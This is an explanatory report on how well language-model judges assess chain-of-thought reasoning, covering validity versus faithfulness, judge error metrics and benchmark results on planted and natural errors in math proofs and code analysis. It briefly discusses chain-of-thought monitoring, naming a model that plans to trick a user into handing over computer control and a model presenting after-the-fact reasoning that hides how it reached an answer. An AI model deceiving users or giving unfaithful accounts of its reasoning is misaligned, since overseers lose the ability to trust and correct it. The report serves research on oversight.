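# Judging a language model's chain of thought: can an outside evaluator assess it, and does it reflect how the answer was produced?

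## What does it mean to judge a model's reasoning?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often write out a line of reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Developers and researchers increasingly use a separate model to judge its quality. That judgment can mislead in two ways. The judge may miss a mistake in the reasoning, or it may approve sound reasoning that has little to do with how the first model arrived at its answer.

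### Why models write out steps

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers, where each position draws in information from the positions before it. The stack produces one new token, which the model appends to its input before running the whole stack again. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains this loop and surveys what this design, called the transformer, can compute.

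A language model has the same number of layers however hard the question is. When each operation in a calculation needs the result of the one before, the model can run out of layers before it finishes. It can get around this limit by writing an intermediate result into the text, then reading it back on the next pass and continuing from there. Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), describe each written token as a kind of recurrent state, meaning memory carried from one step to the next.

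Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, made the idea exact. Without written steps, the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do in sequence. With T written steps, the limit rises to about T, and they proved that a transformer of fixed depth can then solve any problem that a logic circuit of T gates can solve. They also trained transformers on four tasks. Addition modulo a number parallelises easily, and a single layer was enough for its simplest version. The other three (composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating a circuit) probably cannot be parallelised in this way. On those, models without written steps failed or needed a very large number of layers, while models with written steps needed only a few. These results explain why written steps could matter, but they don't prove that a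 commercial model uses its steps in this way on any particular question.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) popularized the practice and defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in ordinary language that lead to the final output. Wei and colleagues put a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model imitated them. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. When the model printed a row of dots in place of the working, accuracy was about the same as with no working, so extra length alone did not cause the improvement. Accuracy was also about the same as with no working when the reasoning came after the answer.

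Today's reasoning models don't need worked examples to write a long chain of thought before answering. Their developers train them to do it, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. But a caveat from Wei and colleagues still applies. They called the chain of thought a window suggesting how the model *might* have reached its answer, and left a full account of the underlying computation as an open question. The model uses all its layers to compute each token, and the reader sees only the token.

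### Generators and judges

The generator is the model that writes the reasoning, and the judge is the model that assesses it. Papers also call the judge a verifier, critic, monitor or autorater. The simplest judge is a general-purpose model instructed to check a solution step by step. A developer can also make a fine-tuned critic by training such a model further on examples of checking. For example, *ScalePRM* (2025) describes sampling eight attempts at each of many problems, having a model write verifications of them, and training on the roughly 63,000 verifications that survive filtering. The resulting judge writes an explanation and a verdict for every step.

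A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the final answer. In the standard version, described in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the model takes in the problem and the solution so far and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose a cut-off to turn that score into a verdict. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5 and takes the first step that scores below it as the location of the error.

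These categories overlap. The survey also covers "generative" process reward models, which write a critique before they score and are hard to tell apart from fine-tuned critics. What a score means also depends on the training data. For the PRM800K dataset, people marked individual steps as right, neutral or wrong. Math-Shepherd, another process reward model, was instead trained on estimates of how often a solution that continues from a given step ends in the right answer. A wrong step that the generator usually recovers from would score well by that measure. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) objects that scores of this sort measure whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step itself is correct.

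### Valid, faithful and plausible

Reasoning is valid if its steps are correct and follow from what comes before them. It is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is plausible if it convinces a reader. In principle, anyone can check validity by looking at the problem and the text. Faithfulness depends on the computation as well as the text.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made a distinction that most later work follows: a faithful explanation matches how the model made its decision, while a plausible one is convincing to people. They wrote about explanations of model decisions in general, before the term "chain of thought" was in use, and were concerned that researchers kept measuring plausibility and reporting it as faithfulness. In their example of the harm, a judge relies on a model's prediction that a defendant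 will reoffend, which comes with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model's prediction is correct.

An invented problem shows how validity and faithfulness come apart. A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20 rolls. How many are left? The answer is 52. Suppose that a stray line from an answer key, "Answer: 52", has also ended up in the prompt. The generator might write either of two texts, and in either case it might have worked the answer out or copied it:

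| Text of the chain of thought | The model worked it out as written | The model copied 52 from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "6 × 12 = 72. 72 − 20 = 52." | Valid and faithful | Valid but unfaithful |
| "6 × 12 = 62. 62 − 10 = 52." | Invalid but faithful | Invalid and unfaithful |

In the lower left cell, the model multiplied wrongly and misread 20 as 10, and the two errors happened to cancel out. In the lower right cell, it already had the answer and produced arithmetic that reached it. A judge who sees only the text can tell the rows apart but not the columns, because the text in each row is the same in both columns. We can stipulate which column applies in a made-up case, but with a real model researchers have to find out by experiment, for instance by planting a hint like this one and checking whether the model's stated reasoning mentions using it.

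All four cells end in 52, so we can't infer either property from a correct final answer. A wrong answer to a well-posed question does show that the reasoning went wrong somewhere, but not whether it was faithful. Correct answers with flawed reasoning are also common in practice. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), mathematicians looked for the earliest error in solutions by twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a flawed step was 3.5% on grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad-level problems. Those models are now old, and the exact rates may not apply to current ones, but the share rose with difficulty for every model tested.

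Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people should not rate faithfulness at all. If people understood the model well enough to rate an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility instead. The argument seems to apply equally to a model that reads only the text. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought that perfect faithfulness would probably never be found, and they called for measures of degree, so the yes-or-no table above is a simplification. Six years later, researchers still use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may measure different aspects of faithfulness, so conclusions vary across tasks and models.

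### Counting a judge's mistakes

We can score a judge against human labels, at least for validity. The two main measures are the share of correct items the judge accepts and the share of wrong items it rejects, where an item is a single step or a whole solution. A missed error is a wrong item that the judge accepts, and a false alarm is a correct item that it rejects.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide a useless judge. Take 100 solutions, of which 90 are correct and 10 are wrong, and compare a judge that accepts everything with one that actually reads them:

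| | Accepts everything | Reads the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Plain accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Balanced F1 | 0% | 85% |

The useless judge scores highest on plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy corrects this by averaging the share of correct solutions accepted (A) and the share of wrong solutions rejected (R), so the ten wrong solutions count as much as the ninety correct ones. Balanced F1 instead takes the harmonic mean of the two shares, 2AR / (A + R), which stays close to the smaller share and is zero whenever either share is zero.

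Llama-3.3-70B was a lopsided judge of this kind when Pandit and colleagues had it check individual steps in olympiad-level solutions. It scored 54.3% on balanced accuracy, which looks slightly better than guessing, but 18.4% on balanced F1. We can calculate from those two scores that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only about 10% of the wrong ones. Some benchmarks require a judge to locate the error as well as reject the solution. In Zheng and colleagues' ProcessBench, a judge gets credit on a wrong solution only if it names the earliest wrong step. Judges are generally better at noticing an error than at locating it.

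Balanced measures don't account for how rare errors are. If the careful judge from the table checks 1,000 solutions of which only 10 are wrong, at the same rates it will reject 8 of the wrong solutions and 99 of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy is still 85%, but someone has to sort through 107 rejections to find 8 real errors.

"False positive" can mean opposite things in this literature. Pandit and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive verdict, so a false positive in their terms would be a wrong step that the judge accepted. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) uses the phrase for a correct step that the judge flagged as wrong. Calling the first a *missed error* and the second a *false alarm* avoids the confusion. "F1" is also ambiguous. ProcessBench uses the name for balanced F1, whereas the usual F1 score combines the share of positives found with the share of positive verdicts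 that are right.

The word "faithful" causes worse confusion. Mittal and Arike call a chain of thought faithful when each step follows from the ones before and no essential step is missing. The correct working with the copied answer would pass that test. In this report, *faithful* means only that the text matches the computation behind the answer. The terms for what Mittal and Arike test are *valid* and *coverage*. Coverage is how much of the reasoning a reader would need to reach the answer is in the text.

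### Who relies on the verdicts

Developers use judges to build models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes judges that filter training examples, supply the reward in reinforcement learning, and send failed steps back for revision. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports a cycle in which a judge of mathematical proofs helps train the generator, whose harder proofs are then used to improve the judge. If the judge misses an error in such a cycle, training rewards the generator for the mistake.

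In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) published a prompt that any capable model can use to score a chain of thought from 0 to 4 on coverage and on legibility (whether a person can follow the text). They recommend that developers run it before deploying a model.

People who monitor deployed systems read the chain of thought for signs of bad intent, such as a plan to trick a user into handing over control of a computer. Validity hardly matters to them, because a badly argued plan still shows an intent to deceive. They need the text to contain the reasoning that the model relied on. Emmons and colleagues concede that nobody can measure faithfulness directly. They rely instead on task difficulty, arguing that if a model cannot do a task without writing, the steps it needs must appear in the text. The problem about the baker's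 rolls is not that hard, and a large model can probably produce the answer, 52, without writing anything down. In that case, the working it displays may be a justification it composed afterward.

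## Can a judge find a wrong or missing step?

Researchers can test whether a judge notices bad arithmetic, even though they can't look up whether a model really worked out the baker's 52 rolls in the way it wrote. They take a solution that people have already checked, deliberately introduce a flaw, and show it to the judge. Because they planted the flaw, they know the right verdict and exactly where the mistake is. The mistakes that models make on their own are harder to control, so *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of human readers, also uses planted errors, one in each flawed piece of reasoning.

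### One bad step in a good solution

To build their C²-Faith benchmark, Mittal and Arike took the human-marked solutions in PRM800K and kept those with at least five steps, all marked right. That left 450 solutions to competition problems, with a median length of 13 steps. In each one they picked a random step between 30% and 90% of the way through and had a language model rewrite it so that it still sounded natural but no longer followed from the earlier steps. In one case "5! = 120" became "4! = 24", which is true but doesn't help a solution that needs 5!. In another, "add 19x" became "subtract 19x".

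The judges were GPT-4.1 and the small reasoning model o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.1, which DeepSeek released in August 2025. In the simplest task, the judge sees the altered step and the steps before it, and has to decide whether the altered step follows from them. To measure false alarms, Mittal and Arike reran the test with the original step restored.

| Judge | Altered steps rejected | Sound steps rejected | Difference |
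|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 65.1 points |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 81.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 71.3 points |

DeepSeek-V3.1 rejects the largest share of altered steps (first column), but it also rejects almost three in ten sound steps, so part of its score comes from a general tendency to reject. To correct for this, we can subtract the share of sound steps rejected from the share of altered steps rejected. A judge that flipped a coin would reject half of each, for a difference of zero. On this measure, DeepSeek-V3.1 drops from first place to last and o4-mini ranks first. Balanced accuracy gives the same ranking (about 91% for o4-mini, 86% for GPT-4.1 and 83% for DeepSeek-V3.1) because it is the same difference on another scale.

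o4-mini caught 93 to 95% of the alterations that changed only a number or an operator. It caught 81% of those that reworded the step more heavily, though there were only 37 such cases. The bad steps it accepted had fewer mathematical symbols and more phrases like "let" and "substitute". A judge can compare a changed number with the line above, but it has to work out what a reworded sentence claims before it can check it.

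All three judges caught 79.8% of the altered steps, and they mostly missed different ones. Mittal and Arike suggest that combining judges could raise detection above 98%. But a panel that rejects a step whenever any member does would also reject at least 29.6% of sound steps, because DeepSeek-V3.1 alone rejects that many.

### Noticing an error and locating it

In a harder task, the judge reads the whole solution and has to give the number of the first step that doesn't follow, or report that there isn't one.

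| Judge | Altered solutions flagged | Right step named | Flawless solutions flagged | Flagging difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% | 53.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% | 34.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% | 39.1 points |

GPT-4.1 flagged more than half of the flawless solutions, so when it flags a flawed one, we can't assume that it found the planted error. It may have marked a correct step as wrong. Naming the right step is much better evidence that a judge found the error, and the best judge did that about two times in three.

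Many of the wrong locations were close to the error. Judges placed the error within two steps of its true location in 76 to 81% of the altered solutions they flagged. On average, they placed it 0.4 to 1.2 steps too early. Mittal and Arike think the judges stop at the first step that looks suspicious. This fits with the false alarms, because a judge that flags sound steps will sometimes stop before it reaches the real mistake.

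Whole solutions draw many more false alarms than single steps, partly because a 13-step solution gives the judge 13 chances to object. If GPT-4.1 rejected each sound step independently at its single-step rate of 11.4%, it would flag about 79% of flawless 13-step solutions (1 − 0.886¹³), which is more than it actually flagged. The prompts may also contribute to the false alarms. Those that Mittal and Arike printed for these two tasks seem to include the steps but not the problem, so a judge could reject a step merely because it uses a number from the problem. They also tried only one prompt per task, and they caution against treating the results as limits on what the models can do.

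### Missing steps

For their last task, Mittal and Arike deleted steps instead of altering them. They removed 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the middle steps at random, then asked the judges to score coverage on the 0 to 4 scale that Emmons and colleagues published. In a 13-step solution, the 70% deletion removes six of the eight middle steps, so the judge sees the first three steps, two middle steps and the last two.

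The judges' average scores fell only slightly, from between 3.75 and 3.90 with 10% of the middle steps deleted to between 2.91 and 3.29 with 70% deleted. A score of 3 means that most of the relevant steps are present. For comparison, Mittal and Arike had GPT-4.1 score the same texts after giving it the complete solution and a list of the deleted steps. Those reference scores fell from 3.47 to 2.17.

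The judges were also poor at telling which solutions had more deleted. At the heaviest deletion, the correlation between their rankings and the reference ranking (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no relation) was 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1. At the lightest deletion, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave full marks to 95% of the solutions, and its correlation was practically zero.

I would not read these scores as entirely the judges' failure, because the reference scores are unreliable. A model that is also one of the judges produced them, and no person checked them. A randomly deleted step may also be one that any reader can fill in. Few teachers would object to a solution that goes straight from 3x + 6 = 21 to x = 5. Some of the judges' generosity is therefore reasonable, but that doesn't explain why they ranked the solutions so badly.

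A newer test found much the same with different judges. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) took solutions to grade-school problems and either deleted a required step or inserted an invented fact. Four open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen2.5 families then judged whether the answer followed. They passed 78 to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. The two Qwen judges passed nearly everything (one approved 148 of 150 solutions), so their results are not very informative. The small Gemma-4-E2B rejected about a fifth of the flawed solutions, whichever flaw they had, and 3.3% of the intact ones. The largest judge, Gemma-4-26B, sometimes caught an invented fact but rarely a missing step. It rejected 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact, 4.7% of those with a deleted step and 2.0% of intact ones. Madiraju points out that the judges only had to decide whether the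 answer followed, so passing a solution is defensible when the missing step is easy to infer.

### People miss gaps too

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested people and models on the same kinds of flaw. They recruited 800 online workers and showed each one image with a short description, a model's step-by-step moral reasoning about it, and the model's verdict. Some of the reasoning had no inserted flaw. In the rest, the researchers had removed a sentence the verdict depended on, introduced a contradiction, or made up a detail. The workers had to decide whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

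The readers reported an error in 69.0% of the texts with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with an omission. They also reported one in 15.5% of the clean texts, and subtracting that rate, as before, leaves 54, 51 and 24 points. Readers who missed a flaw trusted the model almost as much as readers of clean reasoning did (3.12 against 3.23 on a seven-point scale), while those who caught one rated their trust at 1.99. The verdict also affected what they reported, since only 4% found an error in clean reasoning when the verdict matched the benchmark's label, but 27% did when it didn't. Some people seem to have treated a conclusion they disliked as proof of bad reasoning.

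The paper first appeared in 2025, but the current version tests later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Six models caught 70 to 94% of contradictions, 50 to 88% of invented details and 30 to 68% of omissions. They were unreliable even on the omissions they did catch. When Park and colleagues gave a model the same items five times, it identified contradictions in every call but omissions in only 28.4% of calls.

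How well a judge detects omissions depends heavily on how the question is worded. The judge caught 31% of omissions and raised false alarms on 20% of clean texts when asked a generic question about errors. Defining the three flaws in the prompt raised detection to 79% with the same false alarm rate. Telling the judge to look specifically for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. The gap between detection and false alarms was widest with the definitions, at 59 points, compared with 11 for the generic question and 40 for the instruction about missing premises. The increase from 11 to 59 points shows that a low omission score can come from the prompt as much as from the model, so the C²-Faith scores might also improve with better instructions.

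Park and colleagues also looked at unedited reasoning and found omissions, the most common flaw, in roughly 56 to 68% of the texts. I'd be wary of those figures because a model did the labelling, using a prompt that produced false alarms on 20% of clean texts. In a smaller check, the same method found a flaw of any kind in only 19 to 26% of the texts that GPT-5.2 wrote.

### Right verdict, wrong reasons

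In security work, a wrong step can matter even when the final answer is correct. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) studies models that search C code for vulnerabilities. In its opening example, a function releases a block of memory and then reads from it (a use-after-free bug). The model reported the right bug but said that an earlier line released the memory, because an out-of-date comment suggested it did. An engineer who trusted this explanation would patch the wrong place. A judge that read the explanation was misled by the same comment.

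Two security experts then checked the explanations that four recent models gave for 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside facts, such as known bug reports, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. Depending on the model, 19 to 34% of answers relied on claims that nobody could verify from the code provided. The paper's abstract claims more broadly that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. This is hard to reconcile with the experts' results, since the other three models cited almost no outside facts.

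Hu and colleagues built VERA, a tool that has the model fill in a structured form instead of writing prose. The model lists the relevant variables, traces each one along every path through the code, marks which bugs are present and gives a verdict. An ordinary program does most of the checking, for example by comparing the verdict with the model's own entries. VERA flagged flaws in the reasoning behind correct verdicts about as often as behind incorrect ones. On the check for consistency between reasoning and verdict, the rates were 64% for correct verdicts and 59% for incorrect ones.

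According to the paper's headline figure, a judge reading free prose missed 87% of the errors that VERA exposed. That figure counts every VERA flag as a true error, but some could be slips in filling out an unfamiliar form. The judge also read a separate prose answer, which may not have contained the same slip. The paper's own figures for agreement between VERA and that judge imply a lower miss rate, at most 59 to 78% depending on the judge model.

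The planted faults are better evidence because whether a fault is present doesn't depend on VERA. Hu and colleagues corrupted completed forms in 13 ways and had three language models judge them. GPT-4.1 caught 86 to 100% of the verdicts that contradicted the analysis, depending on the type of bug, but only 10 to 44% of faults in the trace, such as a dropped step. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, caught 63 to 79% of the trace faults, but it also reported such faults in 19 to 35% of forms that had some other planted fault.

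Mistral Large, from December 2025, was an exception, catching 94 to 100% of the trace faults with almost no false alarms. VERA's own check did worse, catching 59 to 71% according to the paper's detailed results (the paper's text gives 91.5%, and the discrepancy is unexplained). So a language model can notice a missing step, at least when the reasoning is laid out in a structured form.

### Why a gap is harder to see than a contradiction

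Suppose a solution to the baker's problem reads "6 × 12 = 62. 62 − 20 = 42." A judge can find the mistake by checking the first equation alone. Now suppose the solution reads only "72 − 20 = 52." That equation is correct, so to object, the judge has to ask where 72 came from. The natural way to answer is to work out 6 × 12, and once the judge has done that, nothing seems to be missing.

*LogicGraph* (2026) describes a case in which language-model judges accepted a proof with a missing step. The model QwQ-32B had established two facts and drew a true conclusion from them without citing the rule that connects them. A formal verifier, a program that accepts a step only if the stated premises entail it, rejected the step. The judges accepted it, apparently because they supplied the rule themselves.

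Models have trouble noticing missing text even when no reasoning is involved. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gives them a document and a copy with pieces deleted, and they have to identify what is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, recount the explanation given in *AbsenceBench*, which is that a deleted passage leaves no position in the text for a transformer to draw information from. The benchmark doesn't cover missing reasoning steps, which its limitations section describes as a subtler problem.

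Fox and colleagues studied notes that AI systems write after medical consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed only by a single error in one note, and tested eight judge designs that all used the same GPT-family model without a reasoning phase. The judges saw the transcript and scored each note. When the error was an added or altered statement, they scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94% of cases, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, they did so in 50 to 63% of cases, and guessing would give 50%. Two of the designs showed the same gap when run again with a Gemini model.

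Rewording the prompt and taking several votes made little practical difference. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did help, because it replaced a general question about omissions with questions about particular facts. Even then, the more sensitive of the paper's two methods caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, at a false alarm rate of 6.2%. VERA's form may help in a similar way, because it lists the operations in one place and traces them in another, so a dropped step shows up as a mismatch. But GPT-4.1 had the same form and still missed most of the dropped steps.

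It isn't clear that people generally share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. I suspect the results differ because physicians know what such a message should contain, while online workers reading a moral argument have no similar list in mind, but neither study tested this.

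### Are planted errors a fair substitute for real ones?

I expect a model's own wrong steps to be harder to catch than the errors in most of this evidence, which were planted in otherwise perfect solutions. When a model makes a mistake, it often carries the wrong number forward, so the later steps agree with it. C²-Faith leaves the steps after the altered one unchanged, so a judge that reads the whole solution can also notice the mismatch. Mittal and Arike also acknowledge that a judge may be able to detect some of their rewrites from surface cues.

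With deletions, the bias could go the other way. Random deletion often removes a step that a reader can fill in, while a gap in a model's own argument may be there because the model had no justification for that step. A judge that accepts the first kind of gap might still flag the second.

Hu and colleagues provide some direct evidence on whether planted errors resemble natural ones. They had three models list every error they could find in 3,000 unaltered VERA forms. All but 21 of the 41,365 reported errors fit the categories used to plant errors, and about a quarter concerned missing steps in the trace. However, nobody confirmed that each reported error was real, and a natural error can be much subtler than a planted one in the same category.

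*Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that labels each reasoning step true or false. Its developers tested it mainly on corrupted reasoning, but also on reasoning that the small model Qwen3-4B had written unaided. On Qwen3-4B's reasoning, the method labelled 92% of steps correctly for logic puzzles and 86% for common-sense questions, but it labelled every step correctly in only 50% of the logic texts and 59% of the common-sense texts. It also had the correct final answer to work from, which a judge often lacks.

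Training seems to transfer less well from errors that a program inserted to errors that a trained model made itself. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) draws this distinction, but it studies models correcting their own work, so its negative result bears only indirectly on outside judges.

None of these studies tests the same judge on both planted and natural errors in solutions to the same problems, the comparison that would settle the matter. The alternative to planting errors is to have experts mark the mistakes that models make on their own, which is slow and expensive for olympiad-level proofs.

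## How well do judges grade difficult proofs?

Proofs are a harder test of a judge than problems with a final answer. In the baker's problem, a judge that can't follow the working can still check whether it ends in 52. A problem that begins "Prove that" usually has no final answer to check, because the conclusion is already in the question. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but models mostly write proofs in ordinary prose, so the judge has to follow the argument.

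A single unjustified step can also invalidate an otherwise good proof. In an example from *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model had to prove that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. The model argued that a shortest curve, if one exists, must be a circle, and concluded that the circle is the shortest curve without showing that a shortest curve exists. The expert who marked the proof called this a fatal error, even though the conclusion is true. The only other fault the expert noted was a minor sign-convention error.

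### Olympiad solutions, marked step by step

For their Hard2Verify benchmark, Pandit and colleagues collected mistakes that strong models had made on their own. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. After discarding badly structured answers, they had 200 solutions with a total of 1,860 steps. A team of 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, graded every step with access to the official solutions. The whole process, including three rounds of review, took over 500 hours.

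The annotators marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier error, even if its own logic was sound. They marked 780 steps wrong (42%), and the published percentages imply that 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong steps.

Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 judges, without showing them the official solutions. In one task the judge marked every step, and in another it had to name the first wrong step or report that there wasn't one. These are seven of the 29:

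| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced accuracy, all steps | Balanced accuracy, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% | 86.5% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.4% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5% | 61.7% | 78.1% | 64.0% |
| o4-mini | 97.5% | 52.3% | 74.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% | 70.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% | 56.2% | 52.4% |
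| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% | 55.8% | 41.8% |

The weak judges failed by accepting nearly everything. GPT-4.1 accepted about the same share of correct steps as GPT-5, but it rejected only 14% of wrong steps, compared with GPT-5's 79%. Pandit and colleagues examined the wrong steps that one open model, Seed-OSS-36B, had accepted and found claims with too little support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. Judges showed the same weakness when researchers deliberately deleted steps.

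GPT-4.1 was much stricter on C²-Faith than on Hard2Verify. On C²-Faith, it flagged more than half of the flawless solutions. On Hard2Verify, it flagged 20% of the flawed solutions and one of the 42 correct ones, if we count a solution as flagged when the judge rejects any of its steps. The two tests differ in their prompts, the difficulty of the mathematics and the source of the errors, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of planting errors. It does show that a judge's strictness on one set of problems is a poor guide to its strictness on another.

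When asked to find the first error, GPT-5 accepted 78.6% of the correct solutions and correctly identified the first error in 62.7% of the flawed ones. The wording of the task affects the scores. When the judges instead marked every step and the researchers counted the first rejected step as the answer, GPT-5's balanced accuracy rose from 70.6% to 76.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5% to 66.1%.

### The fall from ProcessBench

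Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the last judge in the table, is a process reward model that had led on ProcessBench, the older benchmark from Zheng and colleagues. Its balanced F1 for finding the first error was 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell further, from 58.0 to 2.5, because it named the right step in only 2 of 158 flawed solutions.

A judge that guessed at random would score well below 50 on this task, because it would also have to pick the right step out of about nine, so Pandit and colleagues are too harsh in describing scores under 50 as worse than random guessing. The drop in scores is still large, and several things could have caused it. The problems are harder, and much stronger models wrote the solutions. Pandit and colleagues count 78.5% of the Hard2Verify items as open-ended, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench. Many process reward models also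 depend on final answers for training, which proof problems usually lack. The percentages reported for the Qwen model fit a set of 100 solutions better than the full 200, so its row in the table may not cover the same proofs as the others.

### University proofs

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) tested judges on university mathematics in *QEDBENCH*. They took 272 problems from textbooks and graduate exams in ten subjects, reworded them, and had five models from 2025 write more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts graded proofs in their own fields on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more counts as a pass. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven judge models then graded the same proofs, using criteria that GPT-5.2 Pro drafted and the experts revised.

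The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, GPT-5.2 Pro 74.1% and DeepSeek-V3 72.2%. Gonzalez and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as the closest to the experts on this measure, but this is partly because its two kinds of mistake offset each other. It passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed, and it failed 12.3% of the proofs that they passed, the highest false alarm rate among the seven judges. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge overall, still passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%.

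The judges' scores were too high in some subjects and too low in others. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's average score was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts accepted proofs that left out routine steps in standard calculations, while the judges deducted points for the omissions. Lowering scores in every subject to correct for leniency would make the complex analysis grades less accurate.

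Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher scores to proofs with more typeset mathematics, but the correlations were weak (0.17 and 0.16), and GPT-5.2 Pro did not show this tendency. Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro stricter criteria that penalized using advanced theorems without deriving them. The correlation between its scores and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, which they took to mean that the model largely ignores such instructions. But the experts had graded only by the more permissive criteria, so agreement with them isn't a good test of whether a judge followed the stricter ones.

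### Proofs that had already confused a judge

To collect proofs that are difficult to judge, Kong and colleagues had several strong models write proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems, then had an open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, check each proof several times. They kept 888 plausible proofs on which its verdicts varied. Experts with doctoral-level training graded each proof as a whole and separated fatal errors, which break the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix.

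| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 47.9 |
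| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro got the best score in the last column, 65.1, which is the paper's headline figure. For that column, another model compared each judge's explanation with the expert's notes, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time on this task. A judge got no credit for wrongly accepting a proof, half credit for rejecting a flawed proof for the wrong reason, and three quarters for finding the fatal error but missing a smaller one. Because of this partial credit, a score of 65.1 doesn't mean that the judge was right about 65.1% of the proofs. If only the verdict counts, GPT-5.5 leads with 76.0.

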